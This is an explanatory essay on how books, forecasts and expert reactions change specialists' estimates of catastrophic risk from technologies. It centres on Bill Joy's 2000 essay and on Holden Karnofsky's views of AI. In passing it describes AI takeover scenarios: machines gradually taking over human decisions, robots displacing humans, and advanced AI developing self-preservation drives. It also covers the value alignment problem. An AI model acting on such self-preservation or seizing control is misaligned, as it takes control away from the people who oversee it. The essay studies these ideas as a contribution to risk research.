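# How forecasts and books change experts' views of catastrophic risk from new technologies

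## What it means for an expert to change their mind about a technology's danger

Several times since the 1930s, scientists and engineers have come to fear a technology that they or their colleagues were building. It happened in nuclear physics around the making of the atomic bomb, in molecular biology in the 1970s, in nanotechnology around 2000 and, on a larger scale, in artificial intelligence (AI) in the 2020s. Many of these people cite a book, an essay or a forecast with dates in it when they explain why they changed their minds. It is hard to say how much these texts mattered. A book may have given its reader good reasons, or it may have come out just as the technology began to do alarming things or respected colleagues began to worry aloud, and been credited with a change that those events caused.

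Part of the difficulty is that "she now thinks it is dangerous" can describe quite different changes of mind.

### Risk, timelines and scenarios

Catastrophic risk is the chance that a technology kills a large share of humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, but researchers set the threshold differently. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey report from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies prediction, sets it at more than a tenth of humanity dying within five years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) uses a stricter test, an outcome that wipes out intelligent life that originated on Earth or drastically and permanently reduces its potential. A plague that killed a billion people and left the rest to rebuild would meet the institute's test but not Bostrom's. Philosophers have not settled the stricter notion either. In *Concepts of existential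 catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) finds it "not completely clear" what the term means and discusses, among other things, whether to define it by lost potential or by lost expected value.

Risk perception is how likely and how bad a person judges a harm to be, whether or not they put a number on it. Most of the historical evidence is about risk perception, since few physicists of the 1930s recorded their estimates as percentages.

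A timeline, a person's estimate of when a technology will reach some capability, means little unless that capability is specified. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the capability was artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a commercial system that outperforms a very good professional at almost all the non-physical work in every desk occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median forecast for the date was 2050.

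Conditional risk is the chance of catastrophe if the capability arrives. It is separate from the timeline, so one person may expect AGI within five years and think it nearly harmless, while another may think it lethal but a century away.

A forecast is a claim about the future definite enough to turn out right or wrong, usually with a date or a probability attached. A scenario is a forecast told as a sequence of specific events. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, in *AI 2027*, wrote the best-known recent example, which begins with "Stumbling Agents" in mid-2025 and goes on from there. They spent nearly a year on hundreds of predictions, then brought in the blogger Scott Alexander to make a story of them; The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) describes the result as, in essence, "rigorously researched science fiction". (Climate scientists use the word in almost the opposite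 sense. Scenarios in the IPCC's *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages*, a glossary from the UN's climate panel, are "neither predictions nor forecasts".)

### Who counts as an expert

Nobody has experience of a technology that does not exist yet, so the experts on it have to be people with related expertise. The obvious choice is the people who build its precursors. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, and warned that these were "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting". *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the first report from the panel behind the AGI estimates above, uses a broader definition that includes economists and technologists as well as computer scientists.

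People who build AI have not necessarily studied its dangers. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or professional experience in machine learning. About 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name. This is a basic idea in the study of AI risk, that advanced systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Those who knew the vocabulary tended to worry more, and Field suspects that some scepticism comes merely from unfamiliarity. But people who already worry also have more reason to read the literature, so the correlation alone can't show that unfamiliarity causes scepticism. Besides, 51% of the sample agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in advanced AI, so many evidently had the idea without knowing the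 term.

Superforecasters have a different sort of authority, based on a proven record of accurate forecasts on short-range questions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute put them in a tournament with domain experts, who had professional knowledge of subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median domain expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any source by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. Neither group has a record on questions that take eighty years to settle. Domain experts also choose their field, and someone who thinks engineered plagues are unlikely has less reason to make a career of studying them.

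### Splitting the risk in two

If a technology can only cause the catastrophe once it has some capability, then the risk within a period is a product:

risk in the period = chance that the capability arrives in the period × conditional risk

Take an engineer who gives a 10% chance that a capability arrives by 2050 and, if it does, a 10% chance that it causes a catastrophe by then. Her estimate of the overall risk is 1%. She might then see a demonstration or read a forecast that convinces her the capability is close, or read an argument that it would be much harder to control than she had supposed.

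| | Chance of arrival | Conditional risk | Risk by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| After the demonstration or forecast | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| After the argument about control | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| After both | 90% | 50% | 45% |

The demonstration alone raises her estimate ninefold, although she has learned nothing about how dangerous the capability is. She may well sign the same open letter as a colleague who never doubted that the capability would arrive but has just changed his mind about whether it can be controlled. An observer who sees only the two signatures will assume that they changed their minds about the same thing.

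The arithmetic also shows why the subject of dispute shifts as a technology matures. Once nearly everyone gives the technology a 90% chance of arriving, further technical progress can add very little to the estimated risk by making arrival more likely, so any large disagreement must be about the conditional risk, the chance of catastrophe if the technology arrives. Something like this had already happened with AI by the spring of 2023, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together eleven people worried about AI and eleven sceptics for an eight-week study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outdo humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median worrier gave 88%. The sceptics' final median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by that date was 0.12%, and the worriers' was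 20%. Dividing one median by another is rough, but it implies a conditional risk of about one in 750 for the sceptics and a little under one in four for the worriers.

How much of the disagreement is about timelines depends, though, on which capability the formula uses. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world, the worriers gave a median answer of 2045 and the sceptics gave 2450. If the formula uses that much more demanding capability, a good part of the disagreement is again about timelines.

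The two factors, whether a technology arrives and how dangerous it would be if it did, are not always independent. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 risk survey, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. Part of that gap is about arrival, since the strongest systems may never be built in the slow scenario. But forecasters also wrote that rapid progress leaves policy and society less time to adapt, which would make those systems more dangerous if they did arrive. A demonstration that changes an expert's timeline can therefore change both factors.

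### Updating and the likelihood ratio

An update is a change in the probability a person assigns to a claim after new evidence or argument. The size of the update should depend on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose the same engineer gives a 10% chance that the capability will arrive by 2050, and a laboratory then achieves an intermediate step. She thinks there was a 60% chance of seeing that step by now if the capability will arrive by 2050, and a 20% chance if it won't, so the likelihood ratio is 3. Multiplying her original odds of 1 to 9 by 3 gives 3 to 9, or a probability of 25%. Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 100 possible worlds, the capability arrives by 2050 in 10, and the step has happened by now in 6 of those. It has also happened in 18 of the other 90. The capability therefore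 arrives by 2050 in 6 of the 24 worlds where the step has happened, or 25%.

Bayesian updating does not easily describe how a book changes an expert's mind. If the author would have written the book whether or not disaster was coming, its existence alone has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should change nobody's mind. Bayesian updating also assumes a reasoner who has already drawn every conclusion that follows from what she knows. Real people have not, so an argument can change their minds by pointing to a consequence they missed. They can also learn from what happens after publication, because able critics who look for a flaw are more likely to find none when the argument is sound.

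It is unclear whether experts follow the rule above even approximately. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that specialists and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament argued for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither side materially changed the other's views. They remark that this would be puzzling if the participants updated by that rule.

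### Four kinds of evidence that a mind has changed

The most direct evidence of what changed an expert's mind is the expert's own account. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, told his readers which book had unsettled him, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, points to ChatGPT. But people compose such accounts afterwards, when they know where they ended up, and crediting a book sounds more respectable than crediting the mood among friends. They may also credit something nobody was studying. In the eight-week study of worriers and sceptics, six worried participants lowered their estimates. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, three of them credited the attention that policymakers and the public had begun to pay to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, rather than the arguments they had spent weeks exchanging.

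Researchers can use dated letters, interviews and papers to avoid relying on experts' memories of what they once believed, but these records are patchy. An engineer who never mentioned danger in 1995 may have thought it was small, distant or someone else's responsibility. Earlier statements that do address danger seldom separate when a technology will arrive from how dangerous it would be once it arrived. For example, "there is nothing to worry about for decades" is a claim about timing, and someone who said it can later become alarmed without changing their mind about what the technology would do.

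Researchers can look for changes of mind by asking experts for probabilities, but the answers depend heavily on how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would outperform humans at every task, and others when every occupation would be fully automatable. The two milestones are nearly the same, yet the dates for a 50% chance were 2047 and 2116. Asking the same people identical questions twice reduces this problem. The Forecasting Research Institute did so over nine months with 264 experts and superforecasters, who rated the impact they expected AI to have by 2040 on a ten-level scale, and 74% of participants ended within one level of where they began.

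Surveys on either side of a text are rarer. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, polled a Harvard audience before and after a talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Soares co-wrote. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median estimate of existential risk from unimpeded AI development went from 50% to 70%. That sounds like a landslide until one learns that the answers came in broad bands, that the mean rose by about 6 points, and that 54 of the 89 did not change their answer. The audience had chosen to come, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. (The paper also gives a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1, which has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. It compares two explanations of why 29 of the 35 people who moved went upward: a real tendency, set after the fact to fit the data as well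 as possible, and a coin toss.)

Field ran the closest thing to an experiment on experts, randomly assigning each a short passage to read. The passages came from Joy's essay, *Situational Awareness* (a 2024 forecast of rapid AI progress), or a magazine article that did not discuss existential risk. Opinions barely changed, and the differences between passages were too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people reached the questions after the reading, and the reading took under five minutes, so a whole book might still change experts' views.

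Changed conduct is the hardest evidence to fake. Experts resign, sign statements or abandon a line of research, sometimes to their own detriment. But their conduct also depends on values, money and temperament, and may not depend on how likely they think a catastrophe is. One sceptic in the institute's study thought that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policy as a 25% chance. Someone who thinks this could move from one estimate to the other without changing what they do.

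### The texts that recur

- 1986: *Engines of Creation*, by K. Eric Drexler, on machines that build things atom by atom and might copy themselves out of control.
- 1999: *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, by Ray Kurzweil, a forecast that computers will overtake human intelligence this century.
- 2000: *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, by Bill Joy, a magazine essay on the dangers of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics.
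- 2014: *Superintelligence*, by Nick Bostrom, on why people might fail to control an AI much cleverer than they are.
- 2020: *The Precipice*, by Toby Ord, on the risks to humanity's survival over the next few centuries.
- 2024: *Situational Awareness*, by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who extrapolates from recent trends to AGI within a few years.
- April 2025: *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, the month-by-month scenario.
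- September 2025: *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the case that superhuman AI would cause human extinction.

### Four explanations

On the argument view, experts change their minds because a text gives them good reasons. On the reception view, they learn most from who endorses the text and whether anyone can rebut it. On the demonstration view, they change their minds because of what they see the technology do, and the text just describes it, beforehand or afterward. On the story-and-interest view, vivid stories, commercial interest and group membership explain expert alarm.

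## The view that arguments and forecasts persuade experts

On the argument view, an expert who credits a book with changing their mind is usually right, because the author pointed out something true that the expert had missed. Even a chip designer can miss something about computers that a popular author notices, since knowing how a technology works is different from predicting what it will lead to, and an outsider is sometimes better at predicting that.

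This is partly because specialists divide up the work. A geneticist knows what a laboratory can do with DNA and a chip designer knows how fast computers improve, but nobody has the job of putting the two together. Bill Joy told Salon in *Killjoy* (2000) that genetic engineers were doing good work but had not dealt with "the confluence of their field and Moore's Law", the long-running trend for chips to double in power every year or two. He expected that anyone with a powerful enough personal computer would eventually be able to design a disease on it.

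Engineers also seldom need to look decades ahead. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, argues that even sophisticated people forecast by assuming that change will continue at its current pace, although the pace itself has been rising exponentially. Joy already thought exponentially, having co-designed three microprocessor architectures, but until 1999 he expected Moore's law to run into physical limits around 2010. He then came to believe that it could last another thirty years, and that by 2030 people could build machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. A millionfold gain in thirty years is twenty doublings, or one every eighteen months. If doubling at that rate had stopped in 2010, the gain would have been about a hundredfold. Joy could therefore raise his forecast from a hundredfold gain to a millionfold one just by changing his mind about when the doubling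 would end.

Finally, an author can make a forecast precise enough for experts to check. According to Princeton Info's *Manifest Technology*, Kurzweil predicted that a personal computer would match the processing power of the human brain around 2020. Experts can test that prediction more easily than the vague claim that technology is getting out of hand. A chip designer can ask whether the assumed rate and the figure for the brain are right, and whether processing power is what matters. Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, thought it wasn't, and objected that faster chips are not necessarily smarter in a reply to Joy excerpted in the Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*. Machines have since become much smarter, but that took new learning methods as well as faster chips, so he had found a real gap in the reasoning from processing power to intelligence. On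 the argument view, if qualified people look for errors like this and find none that matter, they have good reason to believe the forecast.

### How Bill Joy changed his mind

Joy is a good test of this view because he recorded how his own view changed. In 2000 he was chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, the principal designer of Berkeley Unix and a lead developer of Java. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) says his unease began in the autumn of 1998, but he had encountered part of the argument more than ten years earlier.

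In the mid-1980s Bill Joy read *Engines of Creation*, Drexler's book on building things atom by atom. The abundance it predicted made him feel calm. If it was coming anyway, he didn't need to solve so many problems himself or work all night. He also saw the dangers, and told a nanotechnology conference in 1989 that scientists could not simply do their work and ignore the ethics. Then physicists convinced him that nanotechnology might not work, or at least not soon, and he turned to writing software for the internet.

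The 1998 conversation took place in a hotel bar during a technology conference. Joy was sitting with John Searle, a philosopher who studies consciousness, when Ray Kurzweil came over and resumed an argument he and Searle had begun on stage. Kurzweil said that technological progress would accelerate and that people would become robots or merge with them. Searle replied that robots couldn't be conscious. Joy had heard such claims before and considered them science fiction, but now an inventor he respected was telling him that it could happen soon.

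Kurzweil gave Joy a partial preprint of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which described a utopia where people gain near immortality by merging with robotic technology. Joy became more uneasy as he read, and felt sure that Kurzweil was understating the chance of a bad outcome. A passage that Kurzweil quoted from another writer troubled him most. The writer supposes that computer scientists build machines that do everything better than people can, and describes two possible outcomes. In one, people let the machines make the decisions. Because the machines decide better, people accept more and more of their decisions, without anyone handing over or seizing power, until society is too complex to run any other way and switching the machines off would be suicide. In the other, people stay in control, but a small elite runs the machines and no longer needs anyone else's labour. That elite might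 exterminate everyone else if it is ruthless, or keep them as contented, purposeless domestic animals if it is kind.

Readers learned only on the next page that the passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter. Joy considered Kaczynski criminally insane but saw some merit in the passage's reasoning. Joy began handing the book to friends and watching their faces as they found out who had written the passage.

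Joy's case is close to the best possible evidence for the view that arguments persuade experts. He judged the reasoning before he knew whose it was, then learned it came from a man he had strong reason to reject, and did not change his judgement. He did find the passage in a book by someone he admired, so the test wasn't perfectly blind.

Around the same time, he read *Robot*, by Hans Moravec, a leading robotics researcher. Moravec compared people to the marsupials of South America, which northern mammals almost entirely displaced within a few thousand years of North and South America joining. He wrote that in a completely free market, robot industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until humans could no longer afford to live. He thought taxes and laws might delay this, perhaps for a long time, but he expected robots to replace us eventually.

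Joy then flew to Los Angeles to have dinner with Danny Hillis, the co-founder of a supercomputer company. Joy respected his knowledge of the physical sciences more than anyone else's. Hillis told him that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them, but this did not reassure Joy. He had half expected the answer, because Kurzweil's book quoted Hillis as willing to take a silicon body if it let him live to 200.

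In the summer of 1999 the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told Joy that molecular electronics, which uses single molecules as circuit elements, had become practical. Joy writes that this "radically changed" his opinion of nanotechnology. It persuaded him that chips could keep improving until 2030, which would provide enough computing power for the machines Kurzweil and Moravec had in mind. He went back to *Engines of Creation* and was dismayed at how little he remembered of its long section on dangers. Drexler's proposed safeguards now struck him as naive. By October he was speaking publicly. In *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads*, the text of a short talk to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Joy (2000) looks ahead to the computers of 2029.

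| Step | Timeline | Conditional risk |
|---|---|---|
| First reading of Drexler, mid-1980s | Nanotechnology seems possible, perhaps inevitable | Joy sees dangers but feels calm |
| Talks with physicists, around 1990 | Much later, perhaps never | No change |
| Kurzweil in the hotel bar, 1998 | Intelligent robots could come soon | No change |
| Kurzweil's proofs and the Kaczynski passage | Repeats the forecast | Rises |
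| Moravec's book | Little change | Rises |
| Dinner with Hillis | Little change | Hillis plays it down, Joy is unconvinced |
| Hasslacher's news, 1999 | Enough computing power by 2030 | No direct change |
| Second reading of Drexler | Little change | Rises above Drexler's own estimate |

From 1998 on, Joy got his reasons for thinking the machines would come soon mostly from conversation, while his reading mostly affected what he thought they would do once they came. His two readings of Drexler are especially informative because the book was the same both times. In the 1980s its warnings made little lasting impression, and the physicists soon gave him grounds to ignore them. By 1999 he thought the technology was on its way, and the same pages alarmed him. This is roughly how a sensible reader would behave, because the overall risk is the chance that the machines come multiplied by the harm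 they would do. But it means the book could not alarm him by itself. Hasslacher's news might not have either, since a better way to make circuits is unlikely to frighten someone who has never considered what people might build with them.

### Self-replication, knowledge and relinquishment

Joy's argument starts from his view that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics could all create products that copy themselves. A bomb explodes once, but an engineered virus, a microscopic machine or a robot that can build another robot may keep multiplying after its maker has lost control of it, so a small act or an ordinary laboratory accident can do unlimited harm. In Walker's *An Interview with Bill Joy*, Joy compares this to flu, which makes more of itself each time it passes to a new person. He is less worried in the interview about a film villain than about a normal business venture that goes wrong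 in a way nobody foresaw.

A state needs plutonium or enriched uranium, large plants and closely guarded information to make a nuclear weapon. Joy thought the new technologies would need only knowledge, which, unlike uranium, can be copied for free. He told Salon that in the nuclear age only two organisations, the American and Soviet governments, had been able to destroy civilisation. He could imagine managing a world where many companies had that power, but not one where every person did.

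The risk that someone will release a deadly plague grows with the number of actors able to do so, even if none of them becomes madder or more careless. Suppose each has one chance in a million of releasing one in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of a release that year is then one in 500,000 with two such actors and about 63% with a million.

Joy did not expect defences to keep up with attacks. A defender against engineered viruses has to stop every one, including those nobody has seen before, because an attacker has to succeed only once. Drexler had suggested a shield of nanomachines as a kind of immune system for the biosphere, but Joy feared it might attack the biosphere itself.

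The remaining option for Joy was relinquishment, which meant giving up the development of technologies that are too dangerous, by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". His model was America's decision to abandon biological weapons without asking other countries to do so first, because once the weapons existed others could easily copy them. The treaties banning biological and chemical weapons then made such restraint law. Joy wanted inspections on a far larger scale, and he wanted scientists to take an oath like the Hippocratic oath and accept a duty to blow the whistle. He admitted that this would be harder than controlling nuclear arms, because private companies were developing these technologies for profit and inspections would intrude on trade secrets and personal privacy.

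### The same forecast with the opposite policy

Kurzweil agreed with much of this. He wrote that he had helped bring the dangers to Joy's attention, and that at public debates he often ended up defending Joy against people who thought the technologies impossible. But he objected to Joy's remedy. He argued that miniaturisation in every branch of engineering leads to nanotechnology, so no one could stop it by cancelling a single project. He also argued that a government ban would stop responsible researchers but not terrorists. He asked whether anyone would tell millions of cancer patients that their treatments had been cancelled because someone might misuse the same tools.

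Kurzweil instead proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment. Researchers would continue to develop nanotechnology but agree not to build anything that could replicate in a natural environment. They could also design replicators that need instructions from a secure central server, so that any that escaped could not reproduce. Kurzweil conceded that this second safeguard is impossible in ordinary biology, where every cell carries its own instructions. That is a large exception, because he expected engineered pathogens well before self-replicating nanomachines.

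He pointed to computer viruses as evidence that defences can work. People had once feared that these viruses would destroy computer networks, but he estimated that the harm they did was less than a thousandth of the benefit from computers and networks. When critics replied that computer viruses don't kill people, he said that this strengthened his case, since a lethal threat would provoke a far more intense response. But defenders of computer networks learned by failing repeatedly and repairing the damage, whereas the first failure to stop a pathogen could kill tens of millions of people.

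Others, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also accepted Joy's account of the danger but rejected his policy. In *Re: Bill Joy again*, a message to an internet mailing list, Yudkowsky (2001) calls the threats "more or less real" and the remedies "unworkable".

### What the forecasts left out

John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, attacked Joy's forecast itself in *Don't Count Society Out* (2001). They accused him of tunnel vision, saying he had followed the technology forward and forgotten that people would react to it along the way.

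Brown and Duguid gave several examples of forecasts that proved wrong. In 1940 a physicist at Caltech predicted household uranium power and nuclear cars, and dismissed the remaining problems as "difficulties of detail". As late as 1974 experts expected 4,000 American nuclear plants by the end of the century, but only about 100 were running when Brown and Duguid wrote. Thomas Malthus reasoned that by 2000 the population would grow 256-fold and the food supply only ninefold. The population grew about sixfold, because farms became far more productive and people who moved to cities wanted smaller families. More recently, genetically modified crops looked unstoppable until consumers, farmers and regulators turned against them. The company that licensed one type of modified corn earned less than a million dollars from it and then spent hundreds of millions dealing with contaminated crops.

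They also doubted that anything replicates on its own. A replicator needs a suitable environment, and people can change the environment, as they did by building sewers and washing their hands. A virus that kills its hosts too efficiently runs out of hosts. They thought early artificial replicators would be fragile and easy to deprive of what they needed.

Part of this reply no longer holds. Brown and Duguid thought robots posed little threat because computer science was almost as far as ever from building a machine with the language and learning abilities of a five-year-old. They cited a poll at a robotics conference where experts rated the possibility of robots displacing humans at zero out of five. Machines now learn and converse fluently, so the specialists would have done better to listen to Kurzweil on that point.

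Brown and Duguid's argument about society is stronger, but it answers some of Joy's fears better than others. Consumers could stop modified corn because the companies needed buyers, but someone who wants to release a plague doesn't need any. For that case Brown and Duguid relied on laboratories monitoring one another, which may not help much if Joy was right that people would one day be able to do the work at home. They also made him sound more fatalistic than he was. He did write that we were entering the century with "no plan, no control, no brakes", but he also spent several pages on treaties and inspections, which are the kind of controls they wanted.

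Brown and Duguid hoped that people would listen to Joy and that his predictions would fail as a result. If a warning leads people to take precautions and no disaster follows, the forecaster may still have been right about what would have happened without the precautions.

### What Joy said later

On 10 April 2000, three days before Brown and Duguid published the first version of their reply, Salon ran an interview with Joy. He said that his fondest wish was for someone to tell him he was totally wrong, but that nobody had. His critics were mostly fatalists who thought nothing could be done, or who, like Moravec, saw the replacement of humanity as a higher stage of evolution. Joy answered Moravec that culture had long ago replaced natural selection in human affairs, and that people could choose what was in their interest.

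Joy also told Salon that an old friend at Intel had written to say all this was much further off. Joy sent him a couple of references, and the friend was soon discussing nanotechnology with his daughter, who was thinking of studying it. This is slight evidence that texts changed an engineer's timeline, though he may have become interested in nanotechnology without coming to fear it.

Three years later Reiss (2003), in *Hope Is a Lousy Defense*, asked him whether the criticisms had affected him. "Not really," he said, because he thought very few were well considered. He stood by everything he had written. In the same interview he suggested that Moore's law might stop holding around 2014, about sixteen years earlier than he had assumed in the essay. He remained alarmed even though the forecast that had done so much to alarm him had apparently weakened. He had also written two book manuscripts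 but was holding them back. The first was a wake-up call, which he thought people no longer needed after the September 11 attacks. The second was about solutions, and he wasn't satisfied with the ones he had.

By 2004, Joy was thinking mainly about disease. He told The New York Times (*Proceed With Caution*, 2004) that the probability of a "civilization-changing event" was most likely in double digits and perhaps as high as 50%, and mentioned that scientists had recently assembled the polio virus in a laboratory. The next year, the American government published the genome of the 1918 flu virus. In *A recipe for destruction*, Kurzweil and Joy (2005) called this "extremely foolish", asked scientific organisations to agree on limits to such publications, and suggested sharing the full sequence only with scientists who gave security assurances. They had agreed on a form of relinquishment narrow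 enough for Kurzweil to accept, covering only a few dangerous recipes in biology.

Joy also came to sound less worried about extinction. In the essay he had cited a philosopher's estimate that the risk of human extinction was at least 30%, and called it "not encouraging". He later told Huang (2006), in *How much do we need to know?*, that he didn't believe humans would die out this century, though they "could make a pretty big mess". His firm had raised $200 million for biodefence and pandemic preparedness, and he wanted companies to insure against the disasters they might cause, so that the most dangerous work would be too expensive to do. Joy doesn't mention Brown and Duguid in the 2003 or 2006 interview, but insurance markets and professional bodies are closer to the new institutions they had called for than to his original remedy.

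### What the case proves

Joy's story shows that an argument can change a capable engineer's mind even when he has reasons to resist it. He worked for a computer company and had spent his career making computers more powerful. A murderer had written the passage that troubled him most, and Hillis, the friend whose scientific knowledge he trusted most, was not worried. If Joy had simply been following the people he respected, his dinner with Hillis should have reassured him.

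Joy's essay is one man's retrospective account, and we remember him because he changed his mind. Engineers who read the same books and were not persuaded had no reason to write essays about it. Joy also describes being moved by more than arguments. He took Kurzweil seriously in the bar partly because of who Kurzweil was, Hasslacher told him what the technology could already do, and while brooding he remembered a novel about an engineered plague.

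The forecast alone didn't determine how worried people became. Kurzweil supplied it and stayed an optimist, Hillis accepted the prospect calmly, and Moravec thought that humans would probably disappear and that we should be proud of our successors. Moravec's case doesn't fit the split between timeline and conditional risk, because he and Joy could have agreed on both the date and the chance that robots would replace us and still disagreed about whether this would be a catastrophe.

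Joy and Kurzweil may have held similar estimates of the odds. Joy quotes the more optimistic Kurzweil as giving humanity "a better than even chance of making it through", which allows a chance of failure of almost one half. Joy's figure in 2004 went up to 50%, though for a vaguer and probably milder event, a changed civilisation. They may have disagreed mainly about whether the benefits were worth the risk and whether anyone could stop developing the technologies.

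A defender of the argument view can reply that an argument persuades only people who accept its premises, and that Joy had a premise Kurzweil lacked. Joy says his career-long struggle to build reliable software had taught him that people tend to overestimate their ability to design things. He had learned this years before he met Kurzweil. A reader who shares this belief will put the conditional risk higher than one who doesn't, even if they agree on every date in the book.

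## The view that a book persuades through its reception

Bill Joy could test Kurzweil's forecasts against what he had learned in a career designing software and chips, but most readers of a book about a dangerous technology have no comparable experience. They can follow the argument but can't tell whether a specialist would spot a mistake in it. On the reception view, they can still learn something from who endorses the book after publication and whether the people best placed to refute it manage to do so.

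An endorsement is evidence for an argument if the endorser would probably not have endorsed a bad one. A computer scientist who says that her own field may be dangerous knows the subject and has something to lose, so her endorsement should count for more than a celebrity's. Most crank theories go unrefuted because qualified people don't read them, so the lack of a rebuttal is evidence for an argument only if critics have tried to write one.

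### Holden Karnofsky and the experts' silence

Holden Karnofsky has written an unusually full account of changing his mind in this way. He is not an AI researcher, but co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2007 and later led the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he recalls first hearing about the dangers of advanced AI in 2007, from admirers of Eliezer Yudkowsky's research group, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They worried about the "value alignment problem", the difficulty of giving a very powerful AI goals that fit human values.

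Karnofsky could see the logic but felt unqualified to judge it. He was struck most by how few people with relevant expertise endorsed MIRI. He assumed the experts had strong counterarguments and weren't bothering to state them.

By 2012 Karnofsky thought he had identified the main one. MIRI expected advanced AI to be agents, which pursue goals in the world. He thought people might instead build tools, which would offer an answer and leave the user to act on it. Friends in technical jobs found this intuitive, and none of the MIRI supporters he spoke to could explain well why agents were likely. He published a long critique that year, giving both this argument and the lack of endorsements as reasons for doubt.

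His change of mind began before *Superintelligence* had any reception. In 2013 he moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked on AI. He gathered that most of their colleagues had no interest in the subject or avoided it for fear of looking unserious, and did not necessarily have concrete reasons to dismiss it. In June 2014, about a month before the book came out, he wrote that the field was probably neglecting a problem it could usefully work on.

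Karnofsky skimmed *Superintelligence* before its release. He thought Bostrom was making much the same case that MIRI had been making with little success, though more clearly and carefully, and he expected AI researchers to ignore the book or pan it. Instead, it received much favourable attention. Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, agreed that there was a value alignment problem. Karnofsky read the published criticisms and didn't find them compelling. He had supposed that AI researchers had an unstated argument based on the distinction between tools and agents, but he saw none of them use it. Friends in the field also told him that many of Bostrom's points were new to their colleagues, so those colleagues were unlikely to have had refutations ready.

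In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with risks from technology, held a meeting in Puerto Rico for AI researchers and people worried about AI. The resulting open letter was worded so broadly that Karnofsky didn't read it as an endorsement of Bostrom. But reports from the meeting convinced him that he had been wrong about the hidden counterarguments. Karnofsky (2016) concludes in *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About* that no academic field is "the locus of relevant expertise" on the subject.

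Karnofsky's account is better evidence than most accounts of a changed mind, because he had put his earlier views in writing and readers can check them. He ranks the experts' reaction as the most important cause, but another was the rise of deep learning, which trains large networks on data, and of reinforcement learning, which trains systems by trial and error. This led him to think that agents might be easier to build than tools and that people might struggle to see how either reached its decisions. He had also come to trust the effective altruists, a community that tries to work out how to do the most good and that had taken up the issue early.

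### How much a missing rebuttal is worth

Karnofsky put no numbers on his reasoning, but suppose that before publication he had given a 20% chance that AI researchers had no strong rebuttal. If they had one, there was perhaps a 0.2 chance that no strong rebuttal would appear in the year after such a prominent book. If they had none, the chance was perhaps 0.8, rather than 1, because a weak rebuttal might look strong to an outsider. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 divided by 0.2, or 4. His odds therefore rise from 1:4 to 4:4, and his probability from 20% to 50%.

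Years of silence before 2014 would have given him much weaker evidence. Few AI researchers were reading MIRI's work, so the chance of silence might have been 0.9 if they had a rebuttal and 0.95 if they didn't. That ratio of about 1.06 would have raised his probability only from 20% to 21%. A book with no new ideas can therefore still give its readers new evidence if it attracts enough attention that experts would be expected to answer it.

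The figure of 0.2 is the weak point, because some experts with a good answer may have thought the subject too silly to discuss. In *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian 2015), a *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom, the Microsoft researcher Jaron Lanier compares the belief in dangerous AI to a religion and says that "one does not want to criticize other people's religions". If many researchers felt that way, the chance of silence despite a good rebuttal might be 0.6 rather than 0.2. The ratio would then drop to 1.33, and Karnofsky should end at 25%.

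He also had to decide for himself that the criticisms that did appear were weak. A reader who can tell a good rebuttal from a bad one can already judge much of the original argument, so in practice watching the reception can't replace thinking about the content. And if no good rebuttal exists, nobody has shown the danger to be negligible, but it could still be small.

### What Bostrom argued and what the critics said

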